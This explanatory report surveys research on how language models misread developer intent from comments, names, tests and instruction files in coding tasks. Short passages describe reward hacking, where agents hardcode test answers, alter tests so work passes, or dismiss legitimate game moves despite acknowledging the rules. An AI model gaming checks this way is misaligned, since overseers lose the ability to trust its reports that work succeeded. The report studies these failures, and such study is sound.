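# How wrong guesses about developer intent spread in AI-assisted code review, repair, refactoring and agentic software engineering

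## What developer intent is and how a language model infers it

Developer intent is the behaviour that the people responsible for a program want from it, whether or not they have written it down. Software projects seldom record it in full, so a person who changes the program has to infer it from artifacts, which are anything the project stores or produces, such as code, comments, tests, documentation, issue reports and reviews. Large language models now do much of the same work and have to infer intent from the same artifacts. The computer scientist Abhik Roychoudhury regards this inference as the core difficulty of software engineering. In *Agentic AI for Software* (2025), Roychoudhury writes that an engineer who fixes a bug implicitly asks what the software should do and whether the present code does it before editing anything.

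### What each kind of work needs to know

Google's *Code Review Developer Guide* defines a code review as a process in which someone other than the author examines a piece of code. Usually the code is a proposed change. Google's *What to look for in a code review* tells the reviewer to ask whether the change does what the developer intended and whether that intention is good for the users. To answer either question, the reviewer needs a requirement to compare the change with. A lecture on code review from the New Jersey Institute of Technology lists the reviewer's lack of bias from "what was intended" as an advantage. The two views are compatible up to a point. A reviewer without that bias catches mistakes that the author cannot see, but a reviewer who doesn't know the requirement can only check whether the code is internally consistent.

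A unit test is a short program that calls one function with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. Almost any input will do, but the expected value, which testers call the oracle, has to come from somebody's idea of the right answer. Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Software Engineer*, propose that models generate oracles from natural-language specifications. They note that this is difficult because a detailed prompt can often capture the purpose of a whole system but leave out the intent of its individual functions.

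Automated program repair changes a faulty program until it passes a given set of tests. A patch that passes them is called plausible, whether or not it is correct. It may overfit, meaning that it passes the given tests but fails most others. Repair has to change one aspect of the program's behaviour and preserve the rest, so a repair tool must identify which behaviour is wrong and what should replace it. Newer systems often start from an issue report, a request in ordinary language for a bug fix or a new feature, so the tests no longer define the goal. *Project Prometheus* (2026) describes a repair system that has a model reconstruct the missing requirement before asking for a fix, and acknowledges that if the reconstructed requirement is flawed, the patch will correctly implement the wrong behaviour.

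*Definition Of Refactoring* (Fowler, 2004) defines refactoring as a change to internal structure that makes software easier to understand and modify "without changing its observable behavior". By this definition, developer intent hardly matters, because the code should keep its existing behaviour, including any bugs. But somebody still has to decide whether details such as the order of a list of results or the wording of an error message count as observable. And a model that follows a misleading comment when simplifying a function may change what the function does.

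A coding agent can do any of these jobs. According to Roychoudhury and colleagues, such an agent runs on a language model, can use software tools such as a search function or a test runner, and decides for itself which tool to use next. Roychoudhury gives an example of how one agent, AutoCodeRover, infers intent from an issue report and the existing code. The report names a class, ModelChoiceField. The agent looks up the class's signature, then the code of its methods, and refines its estimate of the intended behaviour at each step until it has located the place to change. A successor, SpecRover, writes an explicit statement of what each suspect function is supposed to do. Much of the evidence comes from the code under repair, so the agent has to assume that most of that code is correct to find the part that is wrong.

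Formal specifications rarely exist at the start of a project, according to *Skills for the future software profession* (2026), a report on a software engineering roundtable. Agents will therefore infer specifications from documentation, code and issue reports, and developers will have to judge whether those specifications match what they wanted.

### Why no artifact is authoritative by itself

Anyone can observe what code and tests do by running them. Comments, function names and docstrings (descriptions attached to a function) do not affect execution. These descriptive cues suggest what the code does, but they may be wrong.

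Each source of evidence about intent can mislead. Code shows what a program does, including its mistakes. A test records what its author believed the correct result was, which may be wrong. A user who files an issue report may have misunderstood the feature. Comments and documentation can also become outdated without anyone noticing, even within a week of being written. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) attributes this to the way projects work, since compilers and automated tests check every change to the code but nothing comparable checks the prose.

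Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, are a newer artifact with the same weakness. A coding agent loads them at the start of a session. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, observe that a line like "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command but records how the code looked when somebody wrote the line. Once the team moves to a logging library, the instruction is stale. This happens in large projects too. For 24 days, an AGENTS.md file in the repository of Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent, contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed. Xu and Wu also argue that the way an artifact reaches the model affects how much weight the model gives it. The instruction file arrives as an instruction and the code as the output of a file-reading tool, and training teaches models to rank tool output lower.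 If that is right, the weight a model gives to an artifact may have little to do with how reliable the artifact is.

A very small program is enough to show the difficulty. It adapts an example from Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*:

```python
# Returns True if n is odd.
def check(n):
    return n % 2 == 0
```

The expression `n % 2` gives the remainder when n is divided by 2, so the function returns True for even numbers, which contradicts its comment. The developer may have wanted to detect even numbers and put the wrong word in the comment, or wanted to detect odd numbers and typed 0 instead of 1. Both mistakes produce the same file, so neither reading nor running the code can show which one the developer made. A name such as `is_odd` would lend the comment some support, though a developer can repeat one mistake in two places. Deciding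 between them requires evidence from the code that calls the function, the project's history, or the developer.

The same thing happens in working software. In *DocPrism*, Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025) found a function in the open-source project Hoppscotch that returns a count of collections. Its documentation gives the result as the highest order index plus 1, but the code returns the highest order index itself. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the documentation or the code is wrong without detailed knowledge of the codebase. If the numbering has no gaps, the answer depends on whether the project numbers its collections from 0 or from 1, which the function does not show.

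### Conflict, silence, misreading and disregard

The parity function is an example of semantic conflict, in which a descriptive cue suggests one behaviour and the code has another. Underspecification occurs when the available artifacts do not determine what the developer wants. Deleting the comment above `check` would remove the contradiction, but it would also remove the only sign that the developer may have wanted odd numbers, and the code could still be the mistake. Even with a correct comment, the file does not specify what `check(2.5)` should do.

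*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes underspecification as the gap between a user's intent *I* and the prompt *P*, which is a lossy projection of *I*. The gap contains unstated requirements, constraints the user took for granted, and alternatives the user rejected without leaving a record. Rejected alternatives are easy to overlook because a model can propose one without contradicting anything in the repository.

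A misreading is a model's wrong inference about developer intent, which is different from conflict or underspecification in the project itself. It can occur when the project has either of these problems, and a careful human might then have guessed wrong too. It can also occur when the artifacts are clear. If the comment, the name and the tests all specify odd numbers and the model still writes a check for even ones, better documentation would not have prevented the error.

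Deliberate disregard differs from a wrong guess because the model infers the intent correctly but acts against it, for instance to get a passing score. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behaviour in programming tasks, classifies an agent as reward hacking when it hardcodes the answers to the test cases or alters the tests to change what they accept. Clearer comments would not correct this behaviour, since the model already understood the intent, so it needs a different remedy and is outside the scope of this report.

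A wrong guess about intent and a deliberate shortcut often produce the same output. An agent that changes the expected value in a failing test may have inferred that the test was out of date, or that the test was right and editing it was the shortest way to a pass. *EvilGenie* acknowledges a gray area in heuristic solutions, which solve a problem only roughly but might be a best effort.

Published definitions do not always distinguish wrong guesses about intent from deliberate gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on the evaluation. The definition does not consider what the model understood, so a misreading that happened to score highly would qualify. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* goes further and treats any agent that follows the prompt literally but violates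 the intent as a reward hacker. Under that definition, an honest wrong guess about an unstated requirement can count as hacking, so a reported hacking rate does not measure how often agents deliberately disregard intent.

The final code alone is not enough to tell whether a model misunderstood the developer's intent or deliberately disregarded it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which studies cheating by models in games, offers two kinds of evidence that the cheating was deliberate. In some reasoning traces, the model acknowledges the rules of the game and then dismisses the legitimate moves. Also, a model that has used a hack once almost always uses it again. This repetition makes chance unlikely, but the traces are better evidence because a model that had misunderstood a rule would also break it every time. However, a trace that never mentions the developer's wishes is consistent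 with both misunderstanding and deliberate disregard.

### How often artifacts disagree

Two recent counts suggest that conflicts are common enough for a model's handling of them to matter, though each measures something narrower than developer intent.

Treude and Baltes randomly sampled 356 public repositories from a collection of projects with instruction files and checked those files for references to code that no longer existed. They used DOCER, an existing checker for README files. It extracts anything resembling a code element, confirms that the element existed when the file was first added to the repository, and then searches for it in the current source. DOCER flagged at least one stale reference in 82 repositories (23.0%). In total, it flagged 230 of 18,048 references (1.27%), with a median of one per affected repository.

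One of the researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references by hand and judged only 32 (64%) to be genuine. Since most affected repositories had a single flag or close to it, errors at that rate could remove many repositories from the count. The method also misses references added to the file in later edits, which biases the count downward. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that detection is feasible, not as a precise prevalence. The figure covers only references to names that no longer exist, so the method would not flag the comment above `check`, which refers to nothing that could disappear.

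Xu and colleagues come closer to that kind of conflict with DocPrism, a tool that uses a language model to compare functions with their documentation. They ran it on 1,991 documented functions from 20 popular, actively developed projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java, and checked every flagged function by hand. In 211 of the 1,991 functions (11%), the documentation contradicted the code or described something the code did not do. This is a lower bound, because nobody checked the functions the tool did not flag. One person judged most of the flagged cases, and agreement was substantial where two people judged the same ones. Of the individual errors they confirmed, 47% were descriptions of functionality that conflicted with the implementation, like the missing "plus 1", and 30% were documented features that the code lacked. Others, such as a wrong parameter type, are less likely to mislead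 anyone about a function's purpose.

Xu and colleagues had to exclude cases where the documentation merely omits something the code does, because documentation normally leaves out some of a function's behaviour. When they used ordinary prompts to ask models for inconsistencies, the models flagged between 82% and 97% of the functions, largely for undocumented details.

None of these figures measures how often harm occurs. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) reports an experiment with two Claude models in which a stale line in an instruction file mattered only when the task led the agent to what the line described.

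### The claim under examination

Abdelsalam and colleagues gave four open-weight models short Python functions, some with a conflict like the one in `check`, and asked them to predict the output and write unit tests. Conflicts made the models less accurate at both tasks, and many of the errors matched the misleading cue. From these results, they argue that code review, automated repair, refactoring and agentic workflows are also exposed, because all of these depend on inferring developer intent. A model that follows the wrong source, they reason, will produce a review or a patch that looks useful but carries the wrong behaviour. They tested none of these tasks, and they acknowledge that the results may not generalize to refactoring or to agents that use tools, where outputs are longer and feedback from execution may change which source a model relies on. The models they tested, with 7 to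 8 billion parameters, are also much weaker than those used in current coding agents.

A second reason for caution is that what counts as an error depends on the task. In output prediction, the model has to say what the code will print, so it fails if it follows a comment that contradicts the code. Repair starts from the presumption that the code is wrong somewhere, and the comment may be the best available guide to the fix. A tendency to follow descriptive cues could therefore hurt in output prediction and help in repair. Execution feedback does not remove the ambiguity, because an agent that runs `check(4)` and sees that it returns True still has to find out whether the developer wanted that result.

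## Experiments with conflicting or missing statements of intent

Researchers who study how models misread developer intent usually take code whose behaviour they know and alter or remove the text that describes it. In most of these experiments, the model predicts the code's output, because anyone can check the answer by running the code. But a model can predict an output without inferring what the developer wanted. A wrong prediction therefore shows that a false cue distracted the model, which is only indirect evidence that it would misjudge a developer's intent. Experiments in which the model writes tests or new code examine its reading of intent more directly, but they require researchers to decide what an imaginary developer wanted.

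### One contradiction in a short function

Abdelsalam and colleagues wrote 45 short Python functions in three versions each. In the aligned version, the descriptive cues and the code agree. They made the second version by changing only a word in a cue, such as "even" to "odd", and the third by changing only the code, such as a 0 to a 1. Each conflicting version differs from the aligned one in only one or two places, so a longer or harder function can't explain a difference in a model's answers.

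They tested CodeLlama 7B, which specialises in Python, and three general-purpose models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the first task, the model predicted a function's output, and the prediction was correct if it matched what the code returned. In the second, the model wrote a unit test with three assertions, or checks, on inputs it chose. An assertion passed if the code returned the value the model predicted. The table gives the percentages of correct predictions and passing assertions.

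| Model | Predictions: aligned | Cue changed | Code changed | Assertions: aligned | Cue changed | Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 | 81.1–81.5 | 49.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 | 89.6 | 71.1 | 48.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 77.8 | 50.7 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 | 83.0 | 62.5 | 52.7 |

Conflicts reduced correct predictions by 39.7 percentage points on average. They reduced the pass rate of assertions by 18.5 to 43.9 points, and the reduction was larger for every model when the code had changed than when a cue had. This may be because changing one cue can leave other cues in the function accurate, while changing the code makes them all wrong.

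Abdelsalam and colleagues also checked whether the wrong answers matched the misleading cue. In output prediction, up to 49% of a model's answers to the conflicting versions matched it. Among the assertions, 18–42% matched the cue and 9–23% matched neither the cue nor the code. This suggests the cue caused many of the errors, though the evidence is weaker for functions that return True or False, where any wrong answer matches the cue.

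Up to 15% of the assertions were non-discriminating, meaning they pass under both readings and can't reveal the conflict. Suppose a comment says a function returns true for numbers greater than 10, but the code uses `>=`. A test with the input 12 passes whichever is right. Only the input 10 would expose the disagreement, and a developer who sees the test pass has no reason to look for it.

The pass rates measure agreement with the code, not with developer intent, and Abdelsalam and colleagues acknowledge that no independent specification defines what their functions should do. If the comment is right and the code has a bug, an assertion that follows the comment should fail, so some of the "incorrect" assertions in the table would be useful in a real project.

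The way the researchers chose the functions also limits what the results show. They kept a pair of aligned and conflicting versions only if, in output prediction, at least one of the four models answered the aligned version correctly and gave the cue's answer to the conflicting one. This rule alone turns at least a quarter of the comparisons from right to wrong, so a drop of about 25 points was nearly certain in advance, or slightly less if some answers changed from wrong to right. The rule didn't apply to the assertions directly, but a function that misleads a model in one task will probably mislead it in the other. The experiment shows that the failure exists in all four models, but not how common it is in ordinary code.

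### Where the conflict acts inside the model

The same study looked for where in each model the contradiction changes the answer. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers, 28 in Qwen2.5 and 32 in the other three. At each token, the model holds an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Together, these states are called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final token into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

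Activation patching tests which of these states matter by moving one from one run to another. For a parity function with the comment "even" in one version and "odd" in the other, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the "even" version and store the state at each token and layer.
2. Do the same with the "odd" version.
3. Run the "odd" version again, but at one token in one layer, replace the state with the one from the "even" run. The later layers then continue from the replacement.
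4. Compare the logits of the two candidate answers, True and False, with those from the original runs.
5. Repeat for the other tokens and layers.

Each swap gets a recovery score, which measures how far it moves the model's preference toward that of the other version. A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means the preference fully matches the other version's. For example, suppose the model prefers True by 3 logits in the "even" version and False by 1 in the "odd" version, a gap of 4. If a swap makes the "odd" run prefer True by 1, the preference has moved 2 of those 4 logits, so the score is 0.5. Abdelsalam and colleagues ran the swaps in both directions and ignored scores below 0.3.

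In output prediction, the effect appeared in three stages. The changed word or piece of code had its strongest effect at around layer 2, with a median score of 1.01. Intermediate tokens, of which the median run had only one, had their strongest effect at around layers 10 and 11, with a median of 0.52. The last position before the answer had its strongest effect at around layers 23 to 26, with a median of 1.00. In one run of Qwen2.5, for example, the effect appeared first at the word "odd" in the comment, then at the 0 in the parity expression, and finally at the last position before the answer.

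For test generation, the model was given an assertion that stopped just before the expected value, such as `assert compute(4) ==`, and had to complete it. The effect appeared in the same order as before, with one added stage. After the intermediate tokens in the prompt, the tokens in the unfinished assertion also carried the effect, at around layers 11 to 13. The conflict therefore affects how the model processes the unfinished test before it writes the expected value.

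The high scores at the two ends are almost inevitable. Replacing the changed word's state in an early layer is nearly the same as changing the word back, and replacing the final state in a late layer nearly copies the answer. The result for the intermediate tokens is more informative, because the method did not require the influence to pass through so few of them.

Patching shows that a state at a certain token and layer is sufficient to shift the answer. It doesn't identify the components that produced the state or show that they were necessary for the answer. It also doesn't explain why a model follows the comment in one function and the code in another. Abdelsalam and colleagues hope that a development tool could one day monitor such signals and warn that a model is relying on a misleading cue, but researchers would first have to find components that reliably carry them.

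### False comments and hints in longer programs

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment that didn't select its questions by whether a model had failed them. They tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, on 1,279 output-prediction questions from two existing benchmarks. One contains 800 short synthetic functions, and the other, LiveCodeBench, supplied 479 questions about solutions that people had submitted to programming challenges.

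GPT-4o wrote the misleading comments, and the researchers kept those that were generic and plainly contradicted the code. A typical one describes a variable as having no effect on the result. Placed next to definitions, loops and return statements, these comments reduced accuracy by 13.5 points on average, and print statements with similar text reduced it by 13.3 points. A false hint about the answer, such as a comment giving the return value as 3, reduced accuracy by 11.1 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on LiveCodeBench, the reduction from such hints was 32.1 points.

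This study also tested two of the small models that Abdelsalam and colleagues used. In both experiments, false comments reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by about a quarter and Qwen2.5 7B's by about half, relative to their accuracy on unaltered code. The match may be a coincidence, since one team changed a single cue and the other inserted many false comments. But it makes the selection rule less likely to be the only cause of the drops in the smaller study.

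The abstract of the final version, *CodeCrash*, reports an average relative drop of 23.2% and attributes it to excessive reliance on natural language. In the earlier version, the same figure is a weighted average that gives half its weight to structural changes, such as inserting useless code, which have little to do with false descriptions. The earlier version's separate figure for false comments happens to be similar, at 24.1%.

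Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced the relative performance drop caused by false comments from 24.1% to 14.9%, and the drop caused by false hints from 19.7% to 6.2%. With step-by-step reasoning, false comments reduced the performance of GPT-4o, one of the stronger models, by only 5.0%.

However, reasoning in steps didn't always keep a false comment from affecting the answer. One function starts with an empty dictionary, adds keys from each of its arguments and returns the dictionary. The inserted comments describe the loop as redundant and the update as having no effect. GPT-4o traced the code correctly and worked out the right dictionary, but then accepted the false comment and concluded that the update had done nothing. Its reasoning never mentioned the comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a similar mistake on a function that measures the longest alternating stretch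 in a list. It calculated 4 at the last step but answered 3, the number in a false hint on the final line of the code. A model's written reasoning can therefore be correct without revealing what determined its answer.

Lam and colleagues also instructed three models to ignore comments. Without step-by-step reasoning, the instruction made almost no difference. When the code contained false comments, GPT-4o answered 45.7% of the LiveCodeBench questions correctly without the instruction and 45.9% with it, compared with 64.5% on the original code. With step-by-step reasoning, the instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 70.2% to 82.1%, still ten points below its score on the original code. Even an instruction that worked perfectly would be a poor remedy in practice, because most comments are accurate and a model needs them to infer intent.

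False comments lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 12.3 points in three models trained to reason at length before they answer (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B). False hints hardly affected the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, but on LiveCodeBench they lowered o3-mini's by 19.6 points at its low reasoning setting and 28.4 at its high one. QwQ-32B usually reached the right answer but sometimes kept re-examining it. In four of 479 tasks it produced more than 32,000 tokens. In one of these, it correctly worked out that a function returns −1, came to a hint that the value was 12, rechecked its work repeatedly, tried to justify 12, and ended by printing "Hmm" over and over.

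The effect also depended on the task. When models had to find an input that produces a given output, false comments didn't reduce average accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Many inputs can be correct in this task, and a comment dismissing part of the code encouraged models to look for a simple input that avoided that part. A model could therefore get the right answer by following a false description, so a high score on this task doesn't prove that it understood the code.

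These experiments come closer than the 45 functions to measuring how often false text misleads a model, but the text is unusual. Developers seldom write comments that state a return value or call a whole function pointless. The error in an outdated comment that is wrong about only one edge case is harder to notice, and such a comment might mislead models more or less often than these blatant contradictions.

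### Names that mislead and names that are missing

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) studied names instead of comments. They renamed the classes, functions and variables in Python programs without changing what the programs do, and tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the meaningful names in classes from the ClassEval benchmark with uninformative ones and had the models summarise the code. GPT-4o graded the summaries against reference descriptions on a scale from 0 to 100. Its own score for whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and the scores of the other three models fell by 11 to 20 points. GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game when it had the original names, but without them it described the grid updates line by line and never identified the game. On LiveCodeBench, where most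 variable names are already only one or two letters long, scores fell by at most 5.6 points, because the models could recognise a familiar algorithm from the code alone.

Removing the names leaves the program's intent underspecified but doesn't create a conflict, and a line-by-line description is incomplete rather than false. A programmer who had never seen the Minesweeper class might also have needed time to recognise it. Still, the result suggests that these models infer much of a program's purpose from its names, so a wrong name could seriously mislead them when the task is to explain what code is for.

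Misleading names had a smaller effect on output prediction. Le and colleagues gave functions names that imply the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for one that computes a sum. Accuracy fell by 0.3 to 8.9 percentage points across the four models and two benchmarks. Some of these differences are too small to interpret, since the ClassEval set had only 37 programs, each worth 2.7 points.

Strings of look-alike characters lowered accuracy more than misleading names did in six of the eight comparisons. On LiveCodeBench, they reduced Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 80.2% to 56.4%, while misleading names reduced it only to 75.5%. If the models had been inferring a function's behaviour from its name, misleading names should have lowered accuracy the most. For these larger models, losing track of variables seems to be a bigger problem than relying on a false name.

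Memorisation explains another part of the effect. Le and colleagues changed the programs' inputs and counted how often a model still gave the answer for the old input. Llama 4 Maverick did this on nine LiveCodeBench programs when they had their original names, but on only three when the names were misleading. The original names had apparently helped it recall answers from its training data, so some of the accuracy it lost after the renaming had come from memory rather than from reading the code.

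*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that models follow false names. The researchers gave functions names from unrelated code, and the models' output often moved towards the meaning of that code. One summary by GPT-3.5-turbo described what the false names suggested, even though the implementation contradicted them. The tendency persisted with different prompts and additional training. The effect was smaller when the model had to infer a variable's type and could do so from nearby code.

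The two studies may have reached different results because they used different tasks. Shen and colleagues mainly tested tasks in which a model relates code to a description, such as writing summaries or matching code to documentation, while Le and colleagues tested misleading names only on execution. A pilot study in C++ with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), is consistent with this. When given small code patterns that are easy to misread, the models' explanations stayed much more accurate than their output predictions. The exception was numbers written in octal, or base 8, which the models sometimes read as decimal. Confusing code therefore seems to interfere mainly with predicting execution, and missing or false names with explaining purpose, two abilities that code review requires.

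### Evidence from newer models

The large models Shen and colleagues tested for their 2026 paper were older ones: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments with false comments or misleading names on the leading models of 2026. Lam and colleagues found that larger models were generally less sensitive than smaller ones from the same family, which gives some reason to expect improvement. However, the result for o3-mini shows that better reasoning doesn't automatically make a model safer.

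In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) had models predict program output after changes to the code or its input. GPT-5.2 was brittle under these changes, while models from the DeepSeek-R1 family were more stable but less accurate, with accuracy between 38% and 67%. This is evidence that a 2025 frontier model could still depend on a program's form, but changing an input is different from giving the model a false statement about what the program does.

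*Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) gave code models, including GPT-5.3 Codex, incorrect instructions for repairing a program. A separate check showed each model the buggy patch and the problem description, and tested whether it could recognise the instruction as incorrect. More models could do this than resisted the instruction during repair. On a subset of 100 problems, more reasoning didn't lead to better patches. GPT-5.3 Codex was the only model that kept producing code reliably at higher reasoning settings, but its patches were hardly more correct than without reasoning.

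A model that recognises an instruction as wrong but follows it anyway hasn't misread anything. It may be giving the instruction priority over the problem description.

### Requirements missing from the prompt

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) tested what happens when a developer does not state a requirement. They built 49 problems from HumanEval+, a public collection of small Python tasks. For each problem, they wrote a complete description, then removed some of its requirements to create the ambiguous prompt given to the model. Stated tests check only the requirements left in the prompt, and hidden tests check the removed ones.

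Their main measure, the Intent Violation Rate, is calculated for each problem as follows:

Intent Violation Rate = solutions that pass the stated test but fail at least one hidden test ÷ solutions that pass the stated test

Solutions that fail the stated test don't count, because ordinary testing would catch them. The overall rate is the average over all problems with at least one passing solution.

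One problem asks for the unique elements of a list, and the full description also requires them in ascending order. The stated test expects `[-2, 4, 6]` from the input `[-2, 4, 4, 6, 6]`. Because this input is already sorted, the test is non-discriminating, and a solution that removes duplicates passes whether or not it sorts. A hidden test uses an unsorted list, so only solutions that sort pass. All five of Claude Sonnet 4.6's solutions passed the stated test and failed the hidden one, for a rate of 5/5, or 1.0. Only three of GPT-4.1's five solutions passed the stated test, and all three failed the hidden one. The rate counts only solutions that passed the stated test, so GPT-4.1's is 3/3, also 1.0.

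Across all problems, the Intent Violation Rate was 54.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (95% confidence interval 40.4–68.1%) and 63.5% for GPT-4.1 (50.0–76.5%). The intervals overlap, so the study can't establish that either model is better. Yet both models passed the stated tests more than 92% of the time, so Haing and colleagues conclude that pass rates overstate how well generated code reflects what a developer wanted.

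That conclusion is sound for tests, but the rate is harder to interpret as a measure of how well models infer intent. Another prompt describes a function that swaps the case of each letter and leaves other characters unchanged. In the full description, a string without any letters should be reversed, so `1234` should become `4321`. Nobody could infer this from the prompt, and a programmer who followed it would return `1234`. In a third problem, the prompt describes a function that returns a sorted list, but the hidden requirement is to sort in descending order if the first and last elements add up to an even number. All the solutions from both models failed on these two problems, as almost any person's would have.

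A low rate can be equally misleading. In one task, the models had to find a number's prime factors, but the prompt left out that they should be in ascending order. Every solution from both models met this requirement. The standard method of factorisation finds the smallest factors first, so the models didn't need to infer what the developer wanted.

Haing and colleagues interpret the fact that most problems had a violation rate of either 0 or 1 as a sign that the violations are systematic. Their results for individual problems strengthen that observation, because on all 25 problems where every passing solution from Claude Sonnet 4.6 violated the hidden intent, every passing solution from GPT-4.1 did too. But missing information would produce the same pattern, since every solution from every model will omit a requirement that nothing in the prompt suggests, unless the usual way of solving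 the problem happens to satisfy it. The agreement between the two models is therefore at least as consistent with a gap in the prompts as with a shared weakness in the models.

Other details of the study could have raised or lowered the rate. One person decided what the developer of each function wanted, and another might have judged differently. HumanEval+ is public, so the models may have seen the original problems in training and remembered some of the hidden requirements, which would lower the rate. A Claude model also helped draft some of the hidden tests, although the researchers reviewed all of them. According to the main text, the models saw the stated test, but the prompt template in the appendix contains only the ambiguous description. If the template is right, the models had even less information about what the developer wanted.

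The researchers could separate misreadings from missing information by giving the same prompts to experienced programmers and counting only the requirements that most of them infer. On the unique-elements problem, some programmers would sort the list and others would preserve its order. The researchers could also let the model respond with a clarifying question, as a careful programmer would before choosing between the two. The prompt template ruled this out by requiring only the function, with no explanation, so the model could not flag the ambiguity even if it detected it.

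## How a wrong reading passes into tests, comments and later steps

When a model guesses wrongly what a developer wanted, the guess often ends up in the repository as a test, a comment or a change to the code. The next person or tool to work on the program may then use it as evidence of the developer's intent, usually with no sign that it began as a guess.

### A wrong comment followed through a workflow

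This invented scenario uses the odd/even function `check` to illustrate how a wrong reading could spread. Suppose the developer wanted to detect even numbers, so the code is right and the word "odd" in the comment is a mistake. The team asks a model to write a test, passes any failure to a repair tool and sends the result to a reviewer.

| Step | Comment | Test expects True for | Code returns True for | Visible conflict |
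|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | odd | no test yet | even | comment and code disagree |
| Model writes a test | odd | odd | even | test fails |
| Repair tool edits the code | odd | odd | odd | none |
| Reviewer reads the change | odd | odd | odd | none |

The model follows the comment and writes `assert check(3) == True`. The test fails because the code correctly returns False for 3. To make the test pass, the repair tool changes the 0 in `n % 2 == 0` to a 1. The reviewer sees that the comment, test and code now agree, and approves the change.

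The conflict between the test and the code was last visible when the test failed. Anyone who asked then which was wrong could have looked at the code that calls `check` and perhaps found the answer. After the repair, the old line survives only in the version history, where changing a 0 to a 1 looks like an ordinary bug fix, as it would have been if the developer had wanted odd numbers. The callers now get the opposite of the answer they need, but that reveals the mistake only if somebody tests or uses them.

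The outcome is different if the model writes `assert check(3) != check(4)`. This test is non-discriminating because it passes whether `check` detects odd numbers or even numbers. The test passes, so nobody runs the repair tool and the code stays correct. But nobody notices that the comment still contradicts the code, and a model that later writes a new caller from the comment alone will use the function the wrong way round.

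A mistake can spread through tests, but also through a review that one model writes and another acts on, or through an instruction file that every new session loads.

### When agreement is weak evidence

The reviewer in the illustration had three artifacts that agreed, but the test came from the comment and the new code came from the test. How much a test adds to the case for a comment depends on how likely the test would be to agree with the comment if the comment were wrong:

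odds that the comment is right, given that the test agrees = earlier odds × P(test agrees if comment is right) ÷ P(test agrees if comment is wrong)

Suppose there are only two possible readings, odd and even, and they are equally likely at the start. An independent author who writes the correct test 90% of the time will agree with a right comment 90% of the time and with a wrong one 10% of the time. Agreement is nine times as likely when the comment is right, so it raises the probability that the comment is right from 50% to 90%. If a generator instead copies the comment 90% of the time whether the comment is right or wrong, agreement is equally likely in both cases and the probability stays at 50%.

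Real generators probably fall somewhere in between. If a generator copies the comment half the time and otherwise does as well as the independent author, it would agree with a right comment 95% of the time and with a wrong one 55% of the time. Its agreement therefore raises the probability that the comment is right to 63%. The repaired code is no further evidence, because the tool would have made it match the test whether the comment was right or wrong.

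*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a model that writes both a program and its tests. Everything in the model's context affects what it writes next, so a faulty function influences the tests that follow it. The model may also make the same wrong assumption in both tasks. The code and tests can then be consistent with each other but both wrong.

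Most test generators depend on the code in this way. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) classifies approaches to generating expected values. Of these, 75% give the model the program under test, while only 30% give it a specification and 20% give it documentation.

### Tests written from faulty code

In the illustration, the test followed a wrong comment, as many assertions did in the experiment by Abdelsalam and colleagues. Larger studies have examined the opposite case, in which the code is wrong and the test follows it.

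In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had eleven models write tests for 318 Java methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs and their fixes. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote tests from the buggy version of each method and, separately, from the fixed version. The researchers then ran every test on both versions. A test asserts the bug if it passes on the buggy code and fails on the fixed code, and it finds the bug if the results are reversed.

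When the models saw the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests treated the bug as correct behavior and 2.98% found it. When they saw the fixed code, 0.46% treated the bug as correct and 8.51% found it. One buggy method wrongly treats "abc" as different from "abc" when Java stores them in different kinds of object. A model that saw this code wrote a test that required the two to be unequal.

A model could get the better result with fixed code without understanding the developer's intent, because simply turning the code's behaviour into assertions would also produce tests that fail on the buggy version. This may explain why the models that wrote the most bug-asserting tests from buggy code also tended to write the most bug-finding tests from fixed code. The correlation was 0.90 for the number of tests and 0.72 for their share. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models with better code comprehension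 can be more easily misled.

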